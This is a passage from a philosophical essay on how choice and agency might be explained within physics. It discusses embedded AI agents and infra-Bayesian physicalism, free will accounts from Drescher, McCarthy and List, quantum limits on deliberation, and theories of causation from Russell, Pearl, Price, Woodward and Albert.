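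In both cases the agents end up close to what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. The paper proves that its agents always approach such an equilibrium in repeated games if their starting credences give enough weight to the true universe. Since this happens in both cases, the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, which depends on α. The paper defends a high α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take the possibility of copies seriously, but how high α should be still depends on how one measures simplicity and what else the agent knows.

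Giving weight to the true universe is difficult too, because that universe contains the agent and its method of prediction. AIXI can't do this because its hypotheses leave out AIXI itself. The paper's solution is a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult, and the paper proves that such a predictor exists. Agents that use it can have beliefs about themselves, so they meet Herrmann's demand for richness better than AIXI does. But a universe in this sense already describes the world from one agent's viewpoint, as a record of its acts and observations. The theory doesn't explain how to get such a record from a physical model of many unlabelled agents.

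### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel try to find the agent inside a physical model without bridge rules. Each of their hypotheses covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, and can connect the two. One hypothesis might be that a lamp will be lit if a certain program returns 0 and dark if it returns 1. The agent can be uncertain about the program's output as well as about the lamp, because no agent has time to run every program.

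A rule called the bridge transform then determines which programs a world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if the physical facts are compatible with only one output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later post on the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the physical facts are compatible with both 16 and 42, nobody has ever worked out the product or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. If the only compatible answer is 63, something in the world has computed it. When the link between the output and the physical facts is probabilistic, the rule puts an upper limit on the probability that the world isn't running the program. Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0 and 0.2 if it returns 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for lit and 0.1 for unlit, so the limit is 0.3.

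The agent finds itself by applying this rule to its own source code. It exists wherever the world runs that code, and its observations are the inputs the code runs on. A hypothesis can imply that the world contains no copies of the agent, one or several, so the agent can favour a theory for explaining the agent's existence. The towel over the camera is harmless too, because a change in the laws that depended on those pixels would take a very long description in physical terms. When the agent compares policies, it supposes that its code gives different outputs, as in functional decision theory, but only for inputs the code really receives.

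The theory also requires the agent to represent its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that this approach, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for learners who can't assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. An embedded agent can't assume this because it can't contain a full description of a world larger than itself. The bridge transform relies on this way of representing uncertainty. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 will conclude that every world computes 2 + 2, since no other answer is compatible with its beliefs. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

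The theory requires that running more computations never makes things worse by the agent's standards, a strange restriction on preferences that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. They need it because the bridge transform can show that a world is running a program but never that it isn't, since some unnoticed physical detail might depend on the program's output. An agent that wanted to avoid some computation would have to assume the worst case, in which the world was already running it, and so would have no reason to try to prevent it. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. It may prefer either one to the other, but it must rank having neither as worst and having both as best. A selfish agent must therefore rank death as the worst possible outcome and can never consider an extra copy of itself bad.

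Most people would reject this. They can imagine lives worse than no life at all, and they think adding a world full of misery would do harm. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy calls the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists, because evolution didn't require them to be. That may be true, but it is a weak defence, because someone who would rather die than be tortured forever doesn't seem to be making a mistake about physics.

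*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform. The new transform starts from the possibilities in which as few computations are running as the hypothesis allows, so the agent no longer has to assume that any computation might already be running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but were wary of it. In their original version, a more detailed picture of the physical world can only narrow down which computations are running, and they expected the change to spoil this feature and make it harder for the agent to learn.

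With or without the repair, the agent starts out knowing its own source code, fixed lists of its possible acts and observations, and which programs determine its acts. Jessica Taylor, who prefers to start from first-personal physics, has a separate test for the claim "I effectively run on this computer". The physical facts alone may not determine which computations a world is running. If a hypothesis assumes a mathematical fact, the bridge transform counts that fact as one the world has computed, so the result depends partly on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel suggest that rational agents might still come to agree, because an agent that has learned a hypothesis is itself a physical record of the facts in that hypothesis.

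The woman at the table has no copy of her source code. Anyone offering her one would first have to decide whether it should describe her brain, her whole body, or her body plus the shopping list she relies on to remember things. They could then use the theory to find every place where that code runs, but not to determine which of these systems she is.

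## Accounts of choice that start from third-personal physics

Several philosophers and computer scientists try to naturalise choice by starting with a physics that doesn't mention agents, then stating a condition for making choices that only some physical systems meet. With enough information, an observer watching the woman at the table could check which things in the room meet the condition, without taking up their standpoint or having to find anyone's "I" in the physical model. If the condition is right, the woman's choosing is a physical process, like her digestion, and physics needs no addition to account for it.

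### Choice machines

The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls people "choice machines". *Good and Real* (Drescher 2006) argues that choice arises from deterministic mechanisms. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher imagines a computer program that simulates a small world and fixes everything that ever happens there. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left, and it moves right because it prefers the fruit. Drescher holds that choosing consists of this sort of calculation. On this view, the agent really chooses even though the program had already settled the outcome, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though its program and the list had already settled the total.

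A falling stone is a useful test for any such account. Under Drescher's own definition of choice, which Clark quotes in a 2006 review also titled *Good and Real*, the system itself has to examine what would be the case if it took this or that action, and then select an action according to its preferences. The stone doesn't choose in this sense, because nothing inside it represents what would happen if it fell sideways. It would count as choosing under a looser definition, on which a system chooses whenever an observer could assess its movements as means to a goal. An observer could credit the stone with the goal of reaching the ground, and falling is an excellent means to that goal.

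A chess program counts as choosing because it works out the consequences of various moves before it makes one. In *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), the AI researcher David McAllester compares a person who hasn't decided yet with a chess program that hasn't finished its calculation. The program's move is already determined, but the program still has options in the sense that the rules allow it several moves.

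*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002) gives a more formal version of the idea. One part of the agent's mechanism uses a function, Result(*a*, *s*), which gives the situation that would follow if the agent did *a* in situation *s*, without implying that the agent does *a*. The other part carries out whichever action has the result the agent prefers. In McCarthy's example, John prefers to be richer, so the theory implies that he does the action that would leave him with $2 million rather than the one that would leave him with $1 million. The theory as a whole is deterministic, but the mechanism it describes uses a nondeterministic theory to choose. On this account, the woman's taking the five exists physically only as a representation in her brain.

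The test concerns a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up each position in a table could make exactly the same moves as one that compares the consequences of possible moves, but McCarthy would say that only the second has free will in his sense. He also suggests an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right, and a prize bounces off six baffles and lands with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape trained on 32 settings and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces. However, a learned shortcut that happened to fit all 64 would give the same result.

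None of this settles what a system should suppose would be true if it took an action. Drescher admits that he has no formal theory of this "would be if" relation, and one of his examples shows why he needs one. Like Ahmed's bet on the past, it concerns an earlier state of the universe, specifically the fact that the laws lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. He concludes that he has a choice about this fact, although he can neither cause nor change anything in the past. For the same reason, he recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent and you can see the million.

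Drescher's definition tells us which systems choose, but it doesn't help with the dispute between EDT and CDT. Suppose we build two machines for Newcomb's problem. One holds the contents of the opaque box fixed while it compares the acts, and so takes both boxes. The other lets the contents vary with the act, and so takes only one. Both examine alternatives and select by preference, so an observer would have to count both as choice machines. Drescher can point out that the second machine will usually end up richer, but defenders of CDT have always accepted that.

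### Branching at the level of the person

For Drescher and McCarthy, it is enough that the woman considers taking the five. The philosopher Christian List thinks that taking it must really be possible for her. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he agrees with sceptics that a deterministic physics contains no such possibilities. But physics doesn't contain unemployment either, and unemployment is real. Psychologists and economists explain what people do by describing them as having goals and choosing among several available options. List argues that if these explanations require such options, and nothing else in science conflicts with them, we have good reason to think that the options are real.

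Determinism seems to conflict with them. List answers that the same system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. Many different arrangements of particles can amount to the same state of mind, such as wanting some chocolate. Suppose m1 and m2 are exact physical states of the woman and the room that differ only in microscopic details, and she has the same state of mind in both.

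| | Exact state at noon | State of mind at noon | Exact state a moment later | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | m1 | Comparing the bills | m3 | Takes the ten |
| Second history | m2 | Comparing the bills | m4 | Takes the five |

The laws always take m1 to m3 and m2 to m4, so the physical history never branches. But if we describe the woman only by her state of mind and her acts, her history branches at noon, because the same state of mind leads to the ten in one physical history and to the five in the other.

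The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks this gives her no freedom. He argues in *Once more* (2019) that a person about to choose is in only one physical state. If the woman is in m1, she will take the ten, and it makes no difference to her that someone in m2 would have the same state of mind. On this view, the fork appears only because List's description leaves out the facts that determine what she does.

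List denies that the fork depends on anyone's ignorance. Somebody who knew that the woman was in m1 would still find her state of mind compatible with either act, and that is all indeterminism means at this level. In an interview with Nautilus, he compares the case with weather forecasting, where scientists leave out individual air molecules to focus on larger patterns. He also questions treating the physical level as decisive. He and Marcus Pivato showed that a world could have an endless series of finer and finer levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic. Such a world would have no fundamental level, so the question of whether it was deterministic overall would have no answer.

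This answers the charge of ignorance but not another part of Coyne's objection. We wanted to know whether this woman could have taken the five, and her being in m1 is as much a fact about her as her state of mind is. List thinks we can determine what a person is able to do only through the sciences of human behaviour, which is hard to accept in general. If a tiny clot is about to block an artery in her brain, she may be unable to take either bill, even though a psychologist's description of her would not mention the clot.

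Several critics have tried to reconnect the two levels. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions that List accepts, adds physical determinism, and derives that the agent could not have done otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* offers an "atomic slit case" in which physical details bear on what an agent can do. Much of the dispute concerns Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument: if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, and since neither is up to us, our acts aren't either. List replies in *What's wrong with the consequence argument* that this is a category mistake, because it mixes the physical level with the level of agents. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, answers with a version that links the levels explicitly.

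The woman is actually in m1, so in List's model, supposing that she takes the five means supposing a history that runs through a different physical state. If that history has the same laws, it also has a different past, as on Dorr's view. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, point out that people who reconcile free will with determinism have traditionally denied either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and that either denial has drawbacks. List can avoid choosing between them as long as he discusses only states of mind. But a woman considering one of Ahmed's bets on the past has to think about exact physical states, and List's account offers no guidance in that case.

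The original story of the two bills is more awkward for List. In it, the woman is certain that both bills are genuine and cares only about money. Probably almost every physical state that amounts to this state of mind leads her to take the ten. If every one does, her history doesn't branch even at the level of the person, and List accepts that determinism at that level would rule out free will. Yet she seems to be making a choice as clearly as anyone ever does.

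List can reply that an option is whatever our best theories of choice treat as available, and that these theories distinguish what an agent could choose from what she will choose. The five would then remain an option until she takes the ten. He rejects the suggestion that such options are only possibilities the agent imagines, because this would make everyone who deliberates systematically mistaken. But his reply depends on the options that decision theorists specify, not on branching, and the naturalisation problem was to explain how those options could fit a physical description.

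### Determinism without constraint

In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), Ismael questions whether determinism constrains the woman at all. Determinism relates complete states of the universe, and she is only a small part of it. Her own state at noon doesn't entail what she will do a minute later, because a shelf might fall on her first. In physics such as Newton's, the entailment also runs in both directions, so the complete state of the world today entails its state in 1900 as much as the reverse. Ismael therefore thinks it is a mistake to picture the past as forcing her to reach for the ten.

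On this view, we should explain what a person does by how she is organised. An insect colony can behave in complicated ways with nothing in charge, as each part responds to what is next to it. By contrast, a person gathers information into a single picture of the world and her place in it, and uses this picture to direct her body. Her surroundings affect which bill she takes mainly by affecting what she believes and wants. Ismael regards such a self-governing system as a real source of its acts. An observer could check whether a system has this kind of control. Such control also explains how people can defy predictions they hear.

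A defender of the consequence argument can accept nearly all of this, because the argument requires only that the woman's act follows from the laws and the distant past, and that she has no say over either. It doesn't require that the past pushes anybody. Ismael can answer that the entailment runs the other way too, so it is arbitrary to treat the past as fixed and the act as determined by it. But few people would conclude that the woman has a say over what happened in 1900.

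Ismael's point about the whole universe is also less reassuring than it sounds. Because nothing travels faster than light, the state of the region around an agent is enough, in a deterministic world, to fix what she does a second later, and most of what matters in that region is in her brain and the room. Her own earlier state alone may not constrain her choice, but the worry was that something earlier had settled it.

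The account of self-government doesn't depend on winning this argument, but it does need claims about what the woman would have done with different beliefs or desires. Ismael explains such causal claims in terms of interventions, and it isn't obvious that a physics without agents can supply interventions.

### Selection from outside

A post by Wentworth prompted the comment that named the naturalisation problem. Wentworth hoped to go further and give third-personal accounts of probability and utility themselves. Frequentists define an event's probability as the fraction of trials in which it happens, which an observer can find by counting. Wentworth found the strict form of this view too narrow for most uses. In a looser form, one imagines repeating a single event many times, but Wentworth thought this was no longer third-personal.

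To account for the maximisation of utility, Wentworth suggested looking at selection processes, such as evolution and competitive markets, which may leave behind systems that behave as if they were maximising something. Suppose that many traders bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In every round, each trader divides all her money between heads and tails and gets back double what she put on the winning side. If she always puts 60 per cent on heads, her money grows in the long run by about 2 per cent a round, the best possible rate. If she always puts 90 per cent on heads, it shrinks in the long run by about a quarter a round. After enough rounds, nearly all the money belongs to traders who bet as if they had a credence of about 0.6 in heads. An observer can establish this without knowing what any trader thinks.

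In 2021 Wentworth proposed a programme of "selection theorems", which would show what internal structure a given kind of selection tends to produce. Much of Wentworth's later work has instead been on the original post's other subject, when a simplified description of a system is valid. Other researchers have proved results that fit the programme. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. If so, any sufficiently capable agent should contain something like the first half of McCarthy's mechanism.

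These results don't yet give Wentworth what the reply to Taylor described. The example of the traders relies on a long series of tosses, so it doesn't explain what a credence is for a woman who faces a choice only once. Selection also favours whole policies over single acts. If many machines played Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a reliable predictor, those that took one box would end up with most of the money. A causal decision theorist would say the predictor had rewarded irrational machines. Anyone who bases rational choice on selection therefore has to explain why success under selection is the right standard.

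### What physics a chooser needs

Drescher's machine must be able to store information about its surroundings and use it more than once, which not every physical system can do. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to be able to construct a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They argue that no purely quantum system can meet all three requirements.

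A quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1, can also be in a combination of them called a superposition, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The squared sizes of α and β give the probabilities of finding it in each state. Superpositions normally break down when a system interacts with its surroundings, and the system then looks as if it were in one of a definite set of states. This process is called decoherence. Adlam and colleagues call a system purely quantum if it undergoes neither decoherence nor the collapse that some physicists think measurement causes.

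Such a system has trouble with copying. Somebody deciding whether to walk or take the bus needs the same information about the weather twice, once for each option. This is trivial on an ordinary computer. But suppose a machine correctly copies 0, producing 00, and correctly copies 1, producing 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine acts on each part of a superposition separately, and given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it produces

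α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two separate copies would instead be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero. So no machine can copy every unknown quantum state perfectly, which is the no-cloning theorem. A purely quantum agent could take a state out of its environment, but then its model would describe something that was no longer there. It also couldn't try two actions on the same model.

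Adlam and colleagues next suppose that the environment happens to contain as many identical systems as the agent wants. The agent can now try each action on a different system, but linearity also prevents it from reliably selecting the better action. In one example, the agent wants a system to be in state 0 and can either leave it alone or flip it. The system begins in a superposition with a 3/4 probability of being found in state 0, so leaving it alone would succeed with probability 0.75. The agent instead tests both actions on spare systems and uses the results to control what it does to the last one. It applies a mixture of the two actions and succeeds with probability 0.625, so deliberating makes it less likely to succeed in this case.

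Approximate copying doesn't help much. The best method for making two equally good copies gives each a fidelity of 5/6, where 1 is a perfect match and a state picked at random scores 1/2 on average. Fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies increases, so an agent with more options would have to compare them using worse models.

The problem disappears if the agent knows in advance that everything it deals with will be in one of a fixed set of distinct states. It can then make as many copies as it likes and select the best action every time. In the everyday world, decoherence provides such a set, usually one in which objects have fairly definite positions. Agents can therefore exist in a quantum universe, even one without collapse, but only where decoherence or something like it makes information copyable.

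How much this proves depends on what counts as agency. A thermostat responds to the temperature without comparing any futures, and Adlam and colleagues accept that some researchers call it an agent. They want to explain the kind of deliberation people engage in, and their conditions seem reasonable for that purpose. The result is useful to a third-personalist because it identifies a physical requirement for choosing without mentioning anyone's standpoint. But the conditions already refer to "alternative actions", so Adlam and colleagues explain what an agent needs to compare alternatives without explaining what makes them alternatives for that agent.

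### What "you" can do

A common objection to all these accounts is that they explain when an observer should describe a system as choosing, but not what you yourself can do. The woman might agree that the body at the table is a choice machine and still wonder whether she can take the five.

The third-personalist's best answer is that "you" refers to one of the systems already in the description. If the system at the table can take the five, and she is that system, then she can take the five. She learns something important by working out which system she is, even though the description was already complete, just as the reader of the town map without an arrow does by working out where he is.

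This answer assumes that the woman can find herself in the physical model, but the identical machines Left and Right showed that an agent may not be able to tell from such a model which system it is. List makes a related argument in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*: third-personal facts don't settle first-personal ones, so if the physical facts are all third-personal, they don't settle everything. A third-personalist could accept this. When the woman discovers that she is the person at the table, she learns which abilities are hers, but the discovery doesn't enable her arm to make any new movement. A third-personal physics could therefore leave out a fact about who she is without leaving out an ability to do otherwise.

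The answer therefore seems good enough for "you", but "can" is harder. Drescher's observer can see that the woman compares the two bills, and can say that her hand would have gone to the five if she had preferred it. To choose well, she also needs to know what she would get by taking the five, and in the bets about the laws and the past this depends on what she holds fixed while she imagines taking it. An observer judging her choice would also have to decide what to hold fixed, even with a complete physical description of the room.

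## Whether causation itself depends on agents

A causal decision theorist can tell the observer to hold fixed everything that the woman's act doesn't cause. Kment's rule and Ismael's account of self-government also rely on causal facts. But this helps a naturalist only if physics can supply the causes. Some philosophers think that when we call one event a cause of another, we mean that an agent could use the first to bring about the second. If they are right, a physics without agents has no causes, and a causal account of choice assumes the agents it was supposed to explain. This matters less to evidential decision theorists, because their rule needs only credences.

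### Equations without causes

Russell (1913), in *On the Notion of Cause*, argued that physicists had stopped looking for causes because there are none. In his main example, gravitation, Newton's equations give the planets' positions at any moment, earlier or later, from their positions at two others. Nothing in the equations marks one arrangement as the cause of another, and Russell concluded that there is "merely a formula". For a simpler case, suppose a puck sliding on frictionless ice is 10 metres from the wall at noon and moving away at 3 metres per second. Its distance after *t* seconds is 10 + 3*t*, which gives 13 metres one second after noon and 7 metres one second before. Ismael's point that determination runs in both directions of time therefore goes back at least to Russell.

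Russell also thought that everyday causes were too unreliable to feature in an advanced science. A penny in a slot machine usually produces a ticket, but an earthquake might upset the machine first. To exclude everything that could interfere, one would have to include more and more of the surroundings in the cause, until it was so detailed that it would almost certainly never recur.

Russell applied this to the belief that we can change the future but not the past. He argued that our present wishes depend on the past, so if they had been different, the past would have been different too. Dorr says much the same about acts in a deterministic world. For Russell, the remaining difference is mainly that we remember the past but not the future.

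*Causation, perspective and agency* summarises an influential reply by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. She agreed that physics contains no causal relations, but argued that agents can't do without them, because they need to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones. A farmer may know that the cock always crows before sunrise, but he also needs to know that waking the cock earlier won't shorten the night. According to PhilPapers' *Causal eliminativism*, Russell later became more accepting of causal terms in science, and some philosophers now hold that causation is real but exists only above the level of fundamental physics. They still have to explain where causation comes from and whether agents are part of the explanation.

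### Interventions on a model

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, answers Russell with a two-component circuit. A multiplier doubles its input X to give Y, and an adder adds 1 to Y to give Z. The same two equations, rearranged, describe a different circuit whose input is Z. The two circuits have the same values of X, Y and Z as long as nobody interferes with them. The input values in the table are illustrative.

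| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Y = 2X, Z = Y + 1 | Y = Z − 1, X = Y/2 |
| Nobody interferes | X = 3, Y = 6, Z = 7 | X = 3, Y = 6, Z = 7 |
| Somebody sets Y to 0 | X = 3, Y = 0, Z = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0, Z = 7 |

The last row comes from replacing the equation for Y with Y = 0 and solving again. Pearl calls this replacement surgery on the equations and uses it to define causation. Y causes Z if, after the surgery, the solution for Z depends on the value chosen for Y. So Y causes Z in the first circuit and causes X in the second.

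A causal model therefore contains more information than its equations. The equations Z − Y = 1 and Y + Z = 4X + 1 have the same solutions as either pair in the table, but neither is "the equation for Y", so one can't tell from them which equation to delete. The model also specifies which equation describes which component, and that one component can change while the other stays the same.

Pearl imagines Russell objecting that there is only one model, made up of all the equations of physics. Pearl agrees that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nobody is left outside to interfere. Scientists avoid this by studying a piece of the universe and treating the rest as background. Pearl thinks the choice of piece determines the direction of causation. In his example, a person watches an object as she moves it. If we study the object,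 her hand causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if we study her brain, the light causes her hand to move.

The example is weaker than it looks. The light that reaches her eye affects where her hand goes next, and her hand then affects the light that reaches her eye later. Both causal claims can be true of this loop, with every cause earlier than its effect, so choosing one part of the loop only settles which part we are discussing.

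But Pearl's remark about the whole universe poses a difficulty for an embedded agent. Unlike an engineer studying a circuit, the woman at the table can't stand outside a model that includes her own brain. To work out what would follow from taking the five, she deletes the equation for her act, as Spohn's agent does, but if the model is complete, nothing outside it could have set the act to a different value.

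### Causes as means to an end

In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended an agency theory of causation. Roughly, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They modelled the theory on a familiar account of colour, on which a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in normal conditions. They thought that the idea of a cause depends on our experience as agents in the way that the idea of red depends on our experience as observers. Price (2014) looks back at the theory and its critics in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*. Taylor's agent-first physics similarly ties causation to what an agent's actions could falsify.

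The obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price answered that people can learn this notion without a definition, by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as a child learns what it is for something to look red by being shown red things.

Price now prefers to give up the definition and explain instead how creatures like us came to talk about causes. Our ancestors had to be agents before they could acquire the concept of a cause, but they didn't have to think of themselves as agents. A theorist can describe what they did in causal terms without circularity, because our ancestors didn't need those terms to do it. Price admits that the original reply would not satisfy someone who wants to know what a world must contain for there to be causes in it. Agency already involves causation, so it can't be the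 ingredient from which causation is made. A naturalist who hopes to derive choice from physics is asking a similar question, which the revised reply doesn't answer either.

Another difficulty is that many causes are beyond anyone's control. Nobody can move a continental plate, but moving plates cause earthquakes. Menzies and Price replied that such cases have intrinsic features similar to those of cases we can control, so we extend the idea of a cause to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* objects to this kind of reply with the example of galaxies that attract each other. An agency theorist would have to explain how their attraction is similar to a stone falling on someone's head, and the similarity doesn't seem to lie in anybody's experience. The natural explanation is that the same law of gravitation covers both, but that explanation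 has nothing to do with agents.

The theory also seems to make causation too human, as if there would be no causes without people. Menzies and Price replied that a sunset before there were eyes was still red, because we apply our own standard of redness when we describe it. In the same way, we can say that an asteroid caused extinctions even though no one at the time could have used an asteroid as a means to anything.

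They doubted that agents with different powers would disagree about causes, but Price later changed his mind. He imagines agents in a part of the universe where processes such as melting and mixing run in the opposite direction in time, so that what they call the future is what we call the past. These agents would call our effects causes. Price compares "cause" to "foreigner", a word that people on each side of a border apply to those on the other. Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking.

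Price (2005) traces this dependence to the standpoint of someone deliberating. In his later summary, a person deliberating treats some matters as open to her decision and everything else as fixed, and the fixed matters must include whatever she could know before deciding. We can remember yesterday's breakfast, so we treat it as fixed. Agents with the opposite orientation in time could remember tomorrow's breakfast, so they would treat that as fixed.

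Price also sees causation varying with perspective in a more ordinary example from James Woodward. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't say that a stranger in a distant city caused the death, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought the drugs. We don't regard his visit as a serious possibility, but someone else might. This example is less convincing, because two people could disagree about whether to mention the stranger as a cause and still agree about everything that would have happened if he had come.

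Even the example of the reversed agents doesn't show that physics must start from agents. A physicist might be able to say which events each group of agents would call causes without adopting either group's point of view, just as a geographer can say who is foreign to whom without adopting either country's. Ismael (2015), in *How Do Causes Depend on Us*, argues for a more refined version of Price's thesis that stays closer to what his arguments support. If only the concept of causation depends on agents, then agents explain why anyone thinks about causes, but the relations they pick out could exist in a world without agents.

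### Interventions without agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action can't play the central role that agency theories give it. Suppose a man freely pushes the needle of his barometer to "storm" whenever he sees black clouds. Storms usually follow, but moving the needle doesn't cause them. His experiment is flawed because his pushing depends on the clouds, and it would be just as flawed if a machine did the pushing.

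Woodward's account, from his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, puts the requirement into the definition of an intervention. Something is an intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, if

- it causes X to take some value;
- it overrides the other causes of X;
- it affects Y, if at all, only by way of X;
- it is independent of the other causes of Y.

The man with the barometer does not meet the last condition. He would meet it if he pushed the needle whenever a coin landed heads, and would then find that storms were no more common after he pushed it. Pearl explains that a randomised medical trial works in the same way. Patients who choose their own treatment may choose according to their income, which also affects their health. Assigning treatment by coin toss removes the link between income and treatment.

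The definition of an intervention doesn't mention people, so a lightning strike could qualify and many human acts don't. Price quotes Woodward as saying that "there is nothing logically special about human action". The definition also mentions causes, and Woodward accepts that it can't reduce causation to anything else. It is still useful for finding out whether X causes Y, because one can check its conditions without already knowing the answer.

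Woodward's account gives us only half of what the naturalisation problem requires, because it removes agents but keeps causes, which Russell's equations don't contain. Price argues that Woodward also can't explain why causes come before their effects unless he retains the link to our orientation in time. An agent with the opposite orientation could apply all four conditions, reading "causes" in her own direction, and would count different events as interventions.

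Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, hold that our causal concepts rely on an "infrastructure" in the actual world and may be unreliable when applied to worlds without it. Pearl's circuit has components that can be altered separately, which is the kind of feature that makes causal reasoning useful. If physics can also explain the direction of causation, Woodward has an answer to Price.

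### Why we control the future and not the past

Albert (2000), in *Time and Chance*, and Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, look for this explanation in statistical mechanics, the theory that relates large-scale properties such as temperature to the motions of particles. Suppose a glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube. If we treat every arrangement of particles consistent with how the glass looks as equally likely, the ice will almost certainly have melted further in ten minutes. But the laws governing the particles work the same way in both directions of time, so the same reasoning implies that the ice was also more melted ten minutes ago. To avoid this absurd result, Albert adds the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy, or roughly, a very orderly one.

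The past hypothesis also explains why there are records of the past. In Albert's example, a billiard ball is at rest, and we can't tell from this alone whether it recently hit another ball. But if we know that it was moving ten seconds ago and that only a collision could have stopped it, we can infer a collision without knowing where any other ball is. Albert thinks that all our records depend on the past hypothesis in the way this inference depends on the ball's earlier motion. Without the hypothesis, a photograph of a wedding would more probably be a chance arrangement of ink than the result of a wedding.

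On this account, we can work out what would have happened if the woman had taken the five in three steps.

1. Keep the present large-scale state of the world, except for the very small change in her brain that would amount to deciding on the five.
2. Keep the laws and the low-entropy beginning.
3. Treat all the arrangements of particles that fit these conditions as equally likely, and calculate what probably comes before and after.

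The small change soon makes a large difference to the future, because a different bill ends up in her pocket and she can buy less with it. The large-scale past stays almost the same. The photographs, bank statements and other people's memories are still there, and given that the universe began in a low-entropy state, they are likely only if the events they record took place. The exact positions of particles would have differed at every earlier time, as in the repairs of CDT that let the past vary. Loewer uses counterfactuals of this kind, rather than Lewis's, against van Inwagen's consequence argument.

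Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, calls Albert's account the most influential explanation of why the future depends on the present in a way that the past doesn't. The account is also a good candidate for a third-personal explanation, since the small change in its first step could be to a pebble instead of a brain. Price's reversed agents don't refute it, because melting and mixing also run in reverse where they live. Similarly, "down" points in nearly opposite directions in Spain and New Zealand, and physics can explain both without mentioning anyone's standpoint.

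Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, raises the subtler doubt that the asymmetry may depend on creatures who see the world in large-scale terms, since it appears only when we describe the world that way. But glaciers and steam engines also respond to temperature and pressure, which suggests that large-scale descriptions aren't just a convenience for us.

Critics have mostly objected that the account doesn't keep the past fixed enough. Suppose a doctor tossed a coin yesterday. If it landed tails, he gave the woman a drug that makes people take the smaller bill nine times in ten. If it landed heads, he gave her nothing, and people without the drug take the smaller bill only one time in ten. Suppose no large-scale trace of the toss or the drug survives except in the brain state that counts as her decision. By the three steps, the probability that the coin landed tails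 is 0.9 if we suppose she takes the five, and 0.1 if we suppose she takes the ten. Yesterday's toss therefore seems to depend on what she does today. If the doctor's notes still exist, the dependence disappears, because the notes are part of the present state that we keep.

Albert accepts that we can sometimes influence the past, but he says there are good reasons why we can't tell when this happens, as Stradis (2022) reports in *Backward Causation*. Stradis argues that Albert's account seems to make such influence common, then tries to show how a defender can avoid this result. According to Fernandes, Albert also replies that such influence doesn't amount to control, because nobody could knowingly use it to gain a future reward. She constructs a case in which an act is reliably correlated with several present and past events, and in which Albert's account does imply control of the past.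 To rule this out, she requires that an agent's own evidence leave the decision open when the agent makes it.

This repair makes control depend partly on what the agent knows, as Price would expect. An observer could in principle find out what information a system has stored, so the repair isn't necessarily a retreat to the first person. The coin example is more worrying for causal decision theorists. It has the same structure as the smoking lesion case, where they say an act is only evidence about its hidden cause. If they adopt these counterfactuals without a further condition like Fernandes's, they will sometimes have to treat such evidence as influence and give the same advice as EDT.

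### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

All these accounts explain some counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened, in terms of others. Some people in online discussions of decision theory have argued that this is unavoidable, because one can understand counterfactuals only by using them. If we ask why an agent needs counterfactuals, for example, the natural answer is that she would choose worse without them. And to explain what it means for two theories of physics to disagree, we may have to say what each predicts would happen in an experiment that nobody will ever run.

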